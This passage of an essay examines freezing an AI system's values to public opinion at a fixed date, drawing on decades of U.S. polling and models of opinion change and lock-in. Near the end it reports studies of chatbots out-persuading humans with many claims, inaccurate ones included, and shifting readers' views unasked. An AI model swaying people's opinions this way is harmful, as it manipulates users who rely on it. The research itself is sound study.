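A developer would still have to decide whether to include purchases in the benchmark. One argument for including them is that people reveal what they care about when they have to spend money, which answering a poll doesn't require. An argument against is that purchases also reflect habit, income and what shops stock. The choice would change a system's advice on some questions. Survey answers and votes would support a state ban on small cages, while purchases would probably suggest that people don't mind the cages enough to pay for larger ones.

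### Why the animal case has no score yet

Medical testing is the only animal issue in a 2005 benchmark on which majority opinion is close to reversing. The share of Americans who call testing wrong would have to rise a little further, and stay there through several surveys, to show that the majority had changed sides. It could also fall back, as doubts about global warming did after 2010.

Some critics of the freeze would say we already know that a 2005 benchmark that accepted factory farming would have locked in a grave mistake. Philosophers such as Peter Singer have argued since the 1970s that animals' suffering matters as much as similar human suffering, and on that view factory farming is among the worst things people now do. The critics may be right, and the fact that a majority disagrees doesn't refute them, just as the 94% majority against interracial marriage in 1958 was no evidence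 that it was wrong.

But that makes the treatment of animals a different kind of example from interracial marriage, which nearly every reader now accepts. Most of the public hasn't concluded that factory farming is wrong, so a critic who cites it as a past error has to argue for that conclusion from what animals feel and what people owe them, rather than from opinion polls.

The example is also a weaker argument against a freeze than it seems. If Americans were badly wrong about farm animals in 2005, they still are in 2026, because most still accept raising animals for food. A system that had kept following public opinion would have made nearly the same mistake as one that had stopped in 2005. The example is therefore an objection to using public opinion as the standard, whether or not the developer updates it.

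## How often public opinion moves this far, and how often it turns back

National opinion on wearing fur and on global warming moved much less than opinion on interracial or same-sex marriage. Reviews of many repeated survey questions suggest that smaller changes are more typical.

### How often opinion moves at all

Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, describe a collection of 1,128 questions about government policy that American pollsters asked more than once between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of them, opinion moved less than 6 points, roughly the change needed to rule out sampling error.

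On the other questions they counted 556 significant changes, with more than one on some questions. Of these, 44% were smaller than 10 points and only 13% were as big as 20 or 30 points. That makes about 72 large changes, so at most about 6% of all the questions had one.

Pollsters repeated some of these questions after a few weeks and others after many years, so the 58% is not the chance that opinion on a question will stay the same for any particular length of time. Smith's *Is There Real Opinion Change?* (1994) is more useful here because it gives average lengths of time. It summarises two reviews, one of trends in the General Social Survey and one of trends on questions with a liberal and a conservative side.

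| | 137 General Social Survey trends | 455 liberal/conservative trends, 1936–1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15 years | 14.8 years |
| No significant change | 34% | 10% |
| Change in a straight line | 26% | 24% |
| Partly a straight line, with other movement | 15% | 55% |
| Change with no straight-line part | 26% | 11% |
| Average speed of linear change | 1.1 points a year | 1.3 points a year |

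The reviews disagree a good deal about how many trends are flat. Questions that divide liberals from conservatives may move more than others. Neither speed describes the average question, because both leave out flat trends and those that went up and down. In the first review, only 41% of trends had any linear change, and 6% of those moved faster than 2.5 points a year.

Fifteen years is also short compared with the 66 years since 1960. Opinion that stayed flat for 15 years could still move a long way over the next 50. Views on gay sex, for example, stayed level through the 1970s and 1980s and then changed a great deal.

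These figures also depend on which questions pollsters choose to ask. Pollsters keep asking about live controversies and tend to stop when nearly everyone agrees. Gallup, for example, hasn't asked about interracial marriage since 2021. Nobody tracks opinion on whether it is wrong to rob a neighbour, though a benchmark of public values would presumably include that. The share of values that stay the same is therefore probably higher than either review implies.

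None of these reviews counted how often the majority view reversed, which is what matters for a benchmark based on majority opinion. A 3-point shift reverses a 52% to 48% majority, while a view with 85% support can lose 20 points and keep its majority. The figures on how rare large shifts are therefore don't show how many benchmark entries would no longer match majority opinion.

### Sudden jumps

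Public opinion sometimes moves quickly. In General Social Survey data from 1972 to 1991, Smith found 36 changes of at least 10 points in one year or 15 points in two. These made up 1.4% of about 2,600 intervals.

Events, mostly abroad, explain 14 of the 36 shifts. The largest was a rise of 27 points in confidence in the military between early 1990 and early 1991, when the United States and its allies won the Gulf War. Another ten came from changes in measurement, such as moving a question to a different place in the interview. Only four were part of a long trend, and two of those looked large mainly because one year's figure was a little too low and the next a little too high.

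A developer who froze values in March 1991 would have recorded them at a time when the public was unusually impressed by its army. Averaging several years would mostly avoid this problem, though it would make the freeze date less exact. The same precaution would be easy to take for a 2022 freeze.

Page and Shapiro also checked how often opinion swings back and forth within a few years. It did so on 31 (18%) of the 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to tell. They counted a question only if opinion had moved significantly one way and then back again inside two years, or had shifted at least three times in a four-year span, so they would not have counted a rise and then a fall that each lasted decades.

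They attribute nearly all the significant shifts in opinion to gradual social change, major events or new information. They think the public mostly responds sensibly to the information it gets, but that this information is often misleading, especially about foreign affairs. They cite the government's deceptions over the Vietnam War as an example.

### How long a trend takes to reach a majority

Suppose p percent of the public holds a minority view, and the view gains v points a year. It reaches half the public after

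(50 − p) / v years

At Smith's average speed of 1.1 points a year, a view with 4% support takes about 42 years to reach 50%. Approval of interracial marriage was 4% in 1958 and had passed 50% by 1997, so it took at most 39 years, slightly faster than average. Opinion moved at fairly similar speeds in the other cases with long trend series.

| Question | Change | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of interracial marriage | 4% to 94%, 1958–2021 | +1.4 |
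| Same-sex marriages should be valid | 27% to 71%, 1996–2022 | +1.7 |
| Ban smoking in restaurants | 17% to 59%, 1987–2010 | +1.8 |
| Favour the death penalty | 42% to 80%, 1966–1994 | +1.4 |
| Favour the death penalty | 80% to 49%, 1994–2026 | −1.0 |
| Medical testing on animals is acceptable | 65% to 45%, 2001–2026 | −0.8 |
| Worry a great deal about global warming | 30% to 44%, 1990–2026 | +0.4 |

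Public opinion on interracial marriage is unusual mainly because it kept moving in the same direction for more than 60 years. Support for the death penalty rose at the same speed for 28 years, but then fell for 32.

By the same formula, a view needs to start with at least 50 − vT percent support to become the majority within T years.

| Years after the freeze date | Movement at 1.1 points a year | Smallest minority that reaches half |
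|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5 points | 44.5% |
| 20 | 22 points | 28% |
| 36 (1990 to 2026) | 40 points | about 10% |
| 66 (1960 to 2026) | 73 points | any |

At this speed, a view needs at least 28% support to gain a majority within 20 years. Some trends are faster, such as support for same-sex marriage, which was 27% in 1996. At that rate it would have reached half in about 2017, but Gallup first found a majority for it in 2011. Many trends don't move steadily in one direction, so most views that start at 28% will still be minority views 20 years later.

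The calculation also assumes that a view gains the same number of percentage points every year. Gains usually slow as fewer people are left to convert, but a straight line is a reasonable approximation until a view reaches 50% support.

Five years is barely long enough to detect a trend. A shift of 5.5 points is only just larger than the sampling error for a difference between two polls of 1,000 people, and it is smaller than the 6 points Page and Shapiro required to count a change. A developer who checked a benchmark after five years could find nothing wrong with an entry that most people would reject 20 years later.

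### Opinion that moves against the president

Polls sometimes move without anyone changing their mind. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, 2021) sorts American opinion on 27 issues, each with at least 40 years of data, into three patterns. In the most common one, the public becomes more conservative under Democratic presidents and more liberal under Republican ones.

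Political scientists compare public opinion to a thermostat. People want a certain amount of government, and when policy goes beyond it, they ask for less. In the version Atkinson and colleagues prefer, people can respond this way without following policy closely, as long as they know which party holds the White House and that Democrats generally want government to do more and Republicans want it to do less.

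*Beyond the Thermostat*, an earlier draft by the same four political scientists (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues), includes a simple model in which everyone has a position on a scale from 0 (government should do a great deal) to 100 (very little). Democratic governments set policy at 30 and Republican ones at 70. A third of the public is below 30, a third between 30 and 70, and a third above 70.

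Under the Democrats, only the left-hand third says government should do more, so support for that is 33%. When the Republicans take over and move policy to 70, the middle third says so too, and support rises to 67%. It falls back to 33% when the Democrats return. The majority has reversed twice, although nobody's preferred policy has changed.

A question such as "should government spend more or less on health?" can mislead anyone building a benchmark, because it measures what people want compared with what they have, or think they have. If a developer froze the answer "more", the system would go on recommending more spending, however much the government later spent. Such answers can go out of date quickly. Smith reports that support for more military spending jumped after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the hostage crisis in Iran, but was back at its 1978 level by 1982, by which time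 the crises had faded and the military had grown. A better benchmark would record how much people want the government to spend, though pollsters seldom ask this because few people know the current figure.

The second pattern covers issues on which the parties don't regularly take opposite sides. Opinion on these may hold steady, drift or go in cycles, but it doesn't follow changes of president. The third covers what Atkinson and colleagues call cultural shifts, where opinion keeps moving in one direction under presidents of both parties. The draft lists the issues in each group.

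| Pattern | Issues, according to the draft |
|---|---|
| Opinion moves against the president's party | Taxes, health, defence, welfare, regulation of business, jobs, gun control, the environment, abortion |
| No steady difference between the parties | Education, Social Security, crime, drug treatment, aid to cities, public lands, space, science |
| Lasting shift | Equality for Black Americans, for women, and for gay people |

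Coggins and colleagues sorted the issues into groups by judgement, then tested whether opinion behaved as expected. For each issue, they averaged the yearly changes in opinion, reversing the sign under one party's presidents so that a negative average meant movement away from the president's party. The average was negative for 20 of the 21 issues in the first group, and about half of those 20 averages were statistically significant. On taxes, for example, opinion moved away from the president's party by about 0.7 points a year. The ten issues in the second group showed no consistent pattern.

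Neither of those groups showed a significant long-term trend. Opinion on taxes and health care tends to return to where it was, so freezing it would do less lasting damage than freezing opinion on same-sex marriage. Abortion is an especially good example, since the liberal share on the researchers' combined measure stayed between 60% and 70% for about 50 years.

The third group contains only three of the 34 issues tested. Support for equality for Black Americans rose by about 3.5 points a decade, compared with 4.4 for women's equality and 6.8 for gay people's. These rates are well below Smith's 11 points a decade, probably because each measure combines several questions, including some about spending or affirmative action, on which opinion moved less. So approval of interracial marriage and support for same-sex marriage rose unusually fast, even for the subjects that changed most.

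Part of these shifts came from younger generations replacing older ones. In surveys between 1972 and 2008, 21% of people born before about 1895 gave the strongest answer in favour of equal roles for women, compared with 70% of those born in 1991 or later. But many people must also have changed their minds, because people born in the same years became more favourable by about 0.6 points a year, or more than 20 points over the whole period.

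Calling these shifts permanent may be premature. The draft's data end around 2010, and support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls has since slipped from its peak. *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (Bedard, 2026) quotes a Gallup researcher who says the general trend towards permissive attitudes has levelled off or pulled back in recent years. Surveys can only show that an opinion has not reversed so far.

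### The death penalty

Support for the death penalty has moved as far as support for some famous causes, but it has both risen and fallen. Gallup has asked Americans since 1936 whether they favour the death penalty for a person convicted of murder.

| Date | In favour |
|---|---|
| 1936 | 59% |
| 1966 | 42% |
| 1971 | 49% |
| March 1972 | 50% |
| November 1972 | 57% |
| 1994 | 80% |
| 2011 | 61% |
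| 2021 | 54% |
| 2025 | 52% |
| October 2026 | 49% |

Support for the death penalty reached its low point while lawyers were challenging its constitutionality. In Furman v. Georgia in 1972, the Supreme Court struck down every existing state death penalty law, and in 1976 it allowed new ones. Support had already started to rise by the end of 1972, perhaps partly in reaction to the ruling. According to Gallup's *Death Penalty Support Holding at Five-Decade Low*, when support peaked in 1994, Americans named crime more often than anything else as the country's most important problem, and later discoveries that some people on death row were innocent probably contributed to the decline in support.

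The latest figure, 49%, is the first below half since 1971, as Jones (2026) reports in *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*. Opponents made up 45%. According to Political Wire's *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (2026), Gallup considers the 49% statistically similar to the previous year's 52%. The poll followed a failed execution in Tennessee, and *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution* (Miller, 2026) quotes a campaigner who thinks such failures have horrified the public. That may be right, but Gallup was cautious about a similar explanation in 2011, because support hadn't dropped after earlier widely covered executions.

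A freeze in 1966 would have recorded 42% in favour of the death penalty and a larger share against. A majority benchmark would have set the system against the death penalty, which four-fifths of the public supported by 1994. Reason's *Support for Death Penalty in US Lowest in 40 Years* quotes Gallup as finding in 2013 that supporters had outnumbered opponents in every survey except the one from May 1966, so a developer who used a different survey from that period would have recorded support, by a narrow margin.

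A freeze in 1994 would have recorded 80% in favour. Supporters still narrowly outnumber opponents in 2026, so a majority benchmark from 1994 gives the right side and one from 1966 gives the wrong one. But a distribution benchmark from 1966 is now more accurate than one from 1994, because the 1966 share is 7 points from the latest figure and the 1994 share is 31 points from it.

Nothing in the trend up to 1994 showed that support for executions was about to fall. Support had risen by 1.4 points a year for 28 years, about as fast as approval of interracial marriage, and someone who extended the line would have expected nearly everyone to favour executions by about 2009. A developer who concluded in 1994 that both trends were lasting moral changes would have been right only about interracial marriage. This is a problem both for freezing values and for updating them by extrapolation, since both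 require a view about which recent changes will last.

Poll numbers can't show whether a freeze in 1966 would have been good, because that depends on one's view of the death penalty. An opponent could say that it would have preserved a humane view that the public abandoned during a rise in crime. A supporter could say that a 1994 freeze would have preserved a sound view that the public has since lost the nerve to hold.

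National figures on support for the death penalty hide large differences between groups. Democratic support fell by 28 points between 1994 and 2013, according to Gallup, while Republican support went from an average of 85% in 1988–1999 to 80% after 2000. In 2021, 41% of adults under 35 were in favour, compared with 59% of older adults. By 2024, more than half of adults aged 18 to 43 were opposed, according to Equal Justice Initiative's *Overall Support for the Death Penalty Falls to Five-Decade Low* (2024). Generational replacement may therefore push support down further, although support has recovered from low levels before.

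### Phone polls, online polls and life imprisonment

A developer freezing values in 2026 would find quite different answers on the death penalty in Pew Research Center's and Gallup's polls. *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) reports 66% in favour in Pew's July survey, while Gallup found 49% three months later. Since 2021, support had risen from 60% in Pew's surveys and fallen from 54% in Gallup's.

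Pew now surveys people mostly online, while Gallup's series uses telephone interviews. Three times in 2019 and 2020, Pew ran both kinds of survey at nearly the same time, and support was 9 to 13 points higher online. People may be more reluctant to endorse executions when speaking to an interviewer. The difference in survey method accounts for most of the 17-point gap in 2026, but probably not all of it, and it doesn't explain why the two series moved in opposite directions.

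The result also depends on whether the pollster mentions an alternative. Gallup sometimes asks people to choose between the death penalty and life imprisonment "with absolutely no possibility of parole" (Gallup, *Death Penalty*, 2006). Gallup found that in 2020 about one in five Americans favoured the death penalty on the standard question but preferred life imprisonment when offered the choice. As with smoking sections in restaurants, many people back the stronger measure only when nobody mentions a milder one. A benchmark based on the choice between penalties would be more useful to a system asked how the law should punish murder.

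American judges face a version of the developer's problem. The Supreme Court decides whether a punishment is cruel and unusual by asking whether it fits society's "evolving standards of decency", a test meant to change over time. But the Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Opinion* explains that the Court has been reluctant to measure those standards with polls, because the results vary with the polling firm and the wording. It has looked instead at what state legislatures, juries, prosecutors and governors do. Their decisions have consequences, which probably makes them more considered than answers to a pollster, though they also reflect who holds office and who sits on juries.

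### Which positions gain ground

Pontus Strimling and other Swedish researchers use what they call moral argument theory to predict which way moral opinion will move. They hold that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty appeal to nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal mainly to conservatives. A position with more of the widely appealing arguments on its side has an "argument advantage" and should gradually gain support.

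Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, set this out in a model. Let l be the share of liberals who hold the position with the advantage, c the share of conservatives who hold it, q the share of the population that is liberal, and m = ql + (1 − q)c the share of everyone who holds it. In each period a person hears someone else's argument with probability d, and an argument for the other side changes their mind with probability s. But when a liberal hears an argument against the position with the advantage, the probability is only (1 − a)s, where a is the size of the advantage. The shares then change by

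lₜ₊₁ − lₜ = ds[(1 − lₜ)mₜ − (1 − a)lₜ(1 − mₜ)]

cₜ₊₁ − cₜ = dsq(lₜ − cₜ)

The first term of the first equation represents the liberals who adopt the position, and the second represents those who give it up. If everyone starts at 50% and a is 0.4, the liberal share rises by ds(0.25 − 0.15), or 0.1ds, in the first period. The conservative share doesn't change at first, because conservatives hear equally persuasive arguments on both sides. Once liberals have moved, conservatives meet more people who hold the position, so the conservative share also rises but stays behind the liberal share.

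The group's 2019 study tested the theory on 74 issues in American polls. According to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, the theory explains why support for gay rights grew so fast. The arguments for same-sex marriage are about fairness, and those against it are about authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia or a ban on pornography moves more slowly because both sides have strong arguments about harm or fairness. Nautilus also lists abortion rights and affirmative action among the slower issues.

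The 2025 study extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies, using international surveys that began in the 1980s. To measure the argument advantage, the researchers asked 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments could support each side of an issue. Answers from the two countries matched almost perfectly. Across the 33 issues, the advantage had a correlation of 0.63 with the change in opinion. This is strong for a prediction of this kind, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

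By a simple count of the published estimates, opinion moved in the predicted direction on 19 issues and in the opposite direction on 11. The other three showed either no advantage in arguments for one side or no change in opinion. About half of the misses involved very small changes. The clearest failure was on whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens, where support for equal rights fell even though fairness arguments favour them. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people may have reacted to rising immigration, which the theory leaves out.

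Typical changes were slow. The study measures speed in log odds, where the odds are the share who hold a view divided by the share who don't. For the view that homosexuality can be justified, the odds nearly doubled every decade. The median issue moved by about 0.2 log odds a decade, enough to take a view from 50% support to 55%. At that speed, a minority view would need at least 40% support to become the majority view in 20 years, compared with 28% at Smith's speed. The 0.2 figure is an average across many countries, so it may hide faster changes that cancelled out.

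On most issues the direction of change was fairly stable. For 25 issues with enough data, the changes in the earlier and later halves of the period correlated at 0.66. This suggests that, at least over a few decades, opinion more often keeps moving in one direction than rises and then falls, as support for the death penalty did.

Opinion on the death penalty also fits the theory only in part. Acceptance has fallen in the United States and Britain over the last half-century, which fits because the case against killing is an argument about harm. But the theory doesn't explain why American support rose by 38 points between 1966 and 1994. Fear of crime is a plausible explanation, and like immigration, it is a change in circumstances that the model leaves out.

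Experiments give the mechanism some support. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Arguments about care and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives, while other moral arguments mostly persuaded conservatives, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*. Earlier experiments by other researchers had mixed results.

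Even if the theory correctly explains why some positions spread, it doesn't show whether they should. Someone who thinks loyalty or respect for authority matters as much as fairness could accept all this evidence and conclude that public debate is biased against good arguments.

It is also unclear whether a developer could have used the theory at an earlier freeze date. The researchers measured which arguments support which side recently, after most of the changes had happened, and they assume the answers would have been much the same in the past. People today readily see fairness as a reason to accept interracial marriage, but many white Americans in 1960 may not have, so a developer who ran the same survey then might have found a much smaller advantage.

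## Whether a frozen benchmark would have stopped the changes

By 1997, a benchmark set in 1960 would not have matched most Americans' views on interracial marriage. That would have been bad for couples who asked an AI system that followed it for advice, but it wouldn't by itself have kept anyone else from changing their mind. A freeze causes lock-in only if the benchmark changes what an AI system tells people and those answers hold back whatever is changing public opinion.

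### From a benchmark to the law

| Link | What must hold | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark to model | Developers train models on the benchmark, or refuse to release a model that departs from it | The model picks up newer values from the rest of its training text |
| Model to answers | The old values affect what users read | Few requests touch the question, or the system only describes both sides |
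| Answers to opinion | Many people hear the answers and give them weight | People hear more from friends, television and rival systems |
| Opinion to law | Voters, legislators or judges follow public opinion | Courts or legislatures act before the public does |

A freeze would only have needed to hold opinion steady. In the fastest cases, such as same-sex marriage and smoking in restaurants, support for change grew by less than 2 points a year, so a system that cancelled 2 points a year would have been enough. But it would have had to do this every year for decades.

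The effect of a freeze depends largely on who adopts it. If one company froze its values and its competitors didn't, users who disliked the old answers could switch. A law binding every developer would remove that option and make the third link much stronger.

The last link, from public opinion to law, has been unreliable in both directions. The Supreme Court decided Loving v. Virginia 30 years before Gallup found majority approval of interracial marriage, so an AI would not have prevented the ruling by freezing public opinion. It might have prevented it if the justices and their clerks had used the AI for research.

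### Changed minds and new generations

Public opinion can move because people change their minds or because younger generations replace older ones, and whether an AI could have held it back depends partly on which of these happened. Suppose 20% of the older half of a country's adults support something and 40% of the younger half do, so national support is 30%. Thirty years later the older half has died, and 70% of the new younger half are in favour. If support among the survivors is still 40%, national support is 55%, and the whole rise of 25 points comes from generational replacement. If support among the survivors has risen to 50%, national support is 60%, and changed minds account for the extra 5 points.

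With real surveys, researchers often fit a line of the form

support = b₀ + b₁ × (survey year) + b₂ × (birth year)

Changed minds then contribute b₁ times the number of years between the surveys, and replacement contributes b₂ times the rise in the average birth year. If b₁ is 1 point, b₂ is 0.5 points, the surveys are 20 years apart and the average birth year has risen by 18, changed minds contribute 20 points and replacement contributes 9. The method can't separate the effect of events on people's views from the effect of getting older, because age is the survey year minus the birth year.

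Support for same-sex marriage rose mostly because people changed their minds. *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010* (Baunach 2012) reached this conclusion by applying this kind of method to the General Social Survey, and ranked generational replacement second. A rough check gives the same answer. About two-fifths of adults in 2010 had been too young for the 1988 survey. If support among everyone else had stayed at the 1988 level of 11%, national support could have reached 46% in 2010 only if practically all of these younger adults were in favour.

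Replacement seems to have mattered more for racial attitudes. *Trends in Antiblack Prejudice, 1972–1984* (Firebaugh and Davis, 1988) found that replacement and individual changes of mind both reduced prejudice among white Americans. Gallup's figures on interracial marriage allow a rough estimate for a later period. People aged 50 and over made up a little under half of adults in 2021, and 91% of them approved of interracial marriage. An estimated 55% to 60% of the same people approved in 1991. If they had kept their earlier views, national approval in 2021 would have been around 78% instead of 94%. So about 30 of the 46 points gained since 1991 came from replacement, and the other 16 from people changing their minds.

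An AI could have influenced how generational replacement changed public opinion, even though it couldn't have kept older people alive. Replacement shifts opinion in one direction only if new generations grow up with different views from their grandparents, and those views are learned. A system that children used for homework and advice might have narrowed the difference between generations before any pollster interviewed them.

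### Laws that moved opinion

Laws can also change opinion, which would reverse the last link in the chain. The evidence from same-sex marriage is mixed. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the 2015 ruling. After the ruling, people thought other Americans were more supportive than they had previously believed, but their own attitudes didn't change. That fits Gallup's polls, in which support hardly moved that summer. The ruling could still have had a slower effect, because people who think the public has become more supportive may later become more supportive themselves.

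*Same-Sex Marriage Legalization Associated with Reduced Implicit and Explicit Antigay Bias* (Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues, 2019) draws on about a million responses collected over 12 years from visitors to a research website. Bias against gay people was already falling before states legalised same-sex marriage, and it fell faster afterwards. In states that never legalised it themselves, bias rose after the Supreme Court imposed the change. The faster fall isn't clearly an effect of the law, because the visitors chose to take part and states probably legalised these marriages when local opinion was already shifting.

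Smoke-free laws give a stronger result. Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004. *Reductions in Tobacco Smoke Pollution and Increases in Support for Smoke-Free Public Places* (Fong, Hyland and colleagues, 2006) reports interviews with smokers shortly before the ban and again eight or nine months after it. Their support for a total ban rose from 45% to 77% for restaurants and from 13% to 46% for pubs.

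This change occurred among smokers in less than a year, so generational replacement doesn't explain it. The study also followed smokers in the United Kingdom, which had no such law yet, to check for a general trend. But only one country changed its law, and the Irish public argued about the ban for months before it began, so the publicity may have changed some people's minds. Other smokers may have accepted the ban because they couldn't avoid it. American states that passed bans are even weaker evidence, since rising support was one reason they passed them.

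### What a frozen AI could have held back

An AI couldn't have prevented several causes of the past changes. One was gay people coming out to their families. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, about a third of people who had come to support same-sex marriage said they changed their minds because they knew someone gay. An AI also couldn't have stopped Irish smokers from learning that they could still enjoy pubs without smoke. And if it had taken its facts from current research, it would have helped spread the finding that smoking causes lung cancer.

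Its best chance would have been with moral arguments. The model of Strimling and colleagues, in which a position with better arguments gradually wins, gives a rough idea of how much influence the AI would have needed. Suppose a share f of all the arguments people hear comes from a system that always takes the old side, and everyone responds to arguments as liberals do in the model. If m is the share of people who hold the newer view, someone now hears an argument for it with probability (1 − f)m instead of m. Support stops changing when

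m = (a − f) / (a(1 − f))

where a is the advantage of the newer view's arguments. With a at 0.4, the newer view eventually wins everyone over if the system is silent. It stops at 62.5% if the system supplies a fifth of the arguments and at 50% if it supplies a quarter. At two-fifths it dies out.

So a frozen AI could have kept a view in the minority without coming close to controlling public debate. A quarter of all moral argument is still a lot for one kind of software, and in 1960 most moral argument took place at home, at work and in church. The calculation also assumes that the system argues a side every time. A system with a distribution benchmark would sometimes argue for the newer view or describe the disagreement without taking a side. But conservatives in this model see no advantage on either side, so including them would make the system's task easier. The task would also be easier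 if an AI's arguments were more persuasive than a person's.

### How far chatbots move people

AI's arguments are more persuasive than people's, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems and people trying to change the views of 6,923 participants, mostly on British policy questions. The human persuaders included world champion debaters who had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved their partners by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, while AI moved its partners by about 14. Of the participants who started out opposed and talked to an AI, 48% ended up in favour.

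The AI's advantage over the debaters came from the number of claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human's messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Even so, 1.9 points is about as much as support for same-sex marriage rose in a year, though the scales differ because Gallup counts people in favour and the experiment averaged how far people agreed. If every adult had one such conversation a year on the same question, a frozen system might roughly have cancelled the trend. But the conversations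 typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid to have them. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

A smaller experiment, reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), tested moral judgments instead of views on policy. In it, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work. A chatbot then tried to make them stricter or more lenient. On a 9-point scale, ratings it tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4, and ratings it tried to lower fell by about half a point. Both changes were still there two weeks later.

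The participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that made neutral conversation, so they may not have noticed its influence. However, the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report checks against this, but with so few people I would want the result repeated before relying on it.

A frozen system could shift people's opinions without being told to persuade anyone. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which popular chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had asked the chatbots to be persuasive. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this happened even when the summaries were accurate.

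Other everyday uses of AI have similar effects. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results, and those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position. They moved further when the summary was at the top of the page. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar shift among 2,582 people whose writing software suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. The death penalty was one of the topics, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

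Some results suggest that AI would be better at weakening opinions than at preserving them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 could weaken people's political attitudes but not strengthen them. A freeze mostly needs AI to strengthen attitudes, because it has to keep people attached to what they already think. GPT-4 is an old model, though, and newer ones might be able to do this.

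Users may also stop trusting a system whose values look out of date. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favoured the other party. Most Americans would not have needed to be told that a system still opposed to same-sex marriage in 2020 was biased, and it would presumably have lost influence with the people whose views had moved furthest from its benchmark.

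Whether public opinion becomes law depends on what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues found no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the same kind of system asked people to donate to a children's charity.

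### The feedback loop, and how a freeze would break it

These experiments measure only AI's influence on people. Developers also train AI on what people write and prefer, which can create a feedback loop. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could leave a whole population confident in a false belief.

In their model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes their own observations and also consults the AI, which forms its view partly from everyone else's. People treat the AI as an independent source, so when it repeats their own opinion back to them they count the same evidence twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Confidence that leaves the AI reaches N − 1 people, shrinks or grows by λ₂, and comes back multiplied by λ₁. The loop feeds on itself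 when

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Everyone eventually reaches the truth if the weights are below this threshold, but the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if they are above it. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 exceed the threshold.

A values freeze stops the system from learning values from the public, which sets λ₁ to zero, at least for values. The product is then zero however much people trust the AI, so this kind of lock-in can't happen. The model therefore supports one of the main arguments for a freeze and counts against a system that developers keep realigning to a public it has already influenced.

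A frozen AI could still hold people back by repeating its opinions. Suppose someone gives the AI's opinion as much weight as w observations of their own. After t observations, the AI's share of their belief is w / (t + w). If w is 100, the share is a half after 100 observations and a tenth after 900, so the AI's influence eventually fades. But if people treat every repetition as new evidence, w grows along with t and the AI's share never shrinks. The model also assumes a true value that people can observe. Observation can settle whether smoking causes cancer, but it is much less clear what people could observe to settle a question about marriage.

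Qiu, He and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, each playing a person with an opinion. In every round, another copy summarised all the opinions, and the 100 revised their views after reading the summary. The group ended up near one extreme on all four topics, which included whether population decline is a good thing. The simulated people received no new evidence or personal experience, and the researchers told them how much to trust the summary, so the setup itself produced some of the convergence.

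The evidence from real users is weaker. The researchers analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages. Variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a newer model version replaced an older one. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

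They call this early evidence and say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. Using it here is also a problem because people can write about fewer subjects while disagreeing as much as ever. To the extent that new versions caused the drops, the problem is updating, which a freeze would stop.

### Nine centuries in simulation

ProgressGym also tests how well an AI could keep up with changing values. Qiu and colleagues use historical models as stand-ins for the people of nine centuries. They made 18 models, a small one and a large one for each century, by further training Llama 3, a modern language model, on 38 gigabytes of historical text. To compare two models, they asked each 5,104 moral questions, condensed the answers into 19 scores, and measured how closely the two sets of scores agreed.

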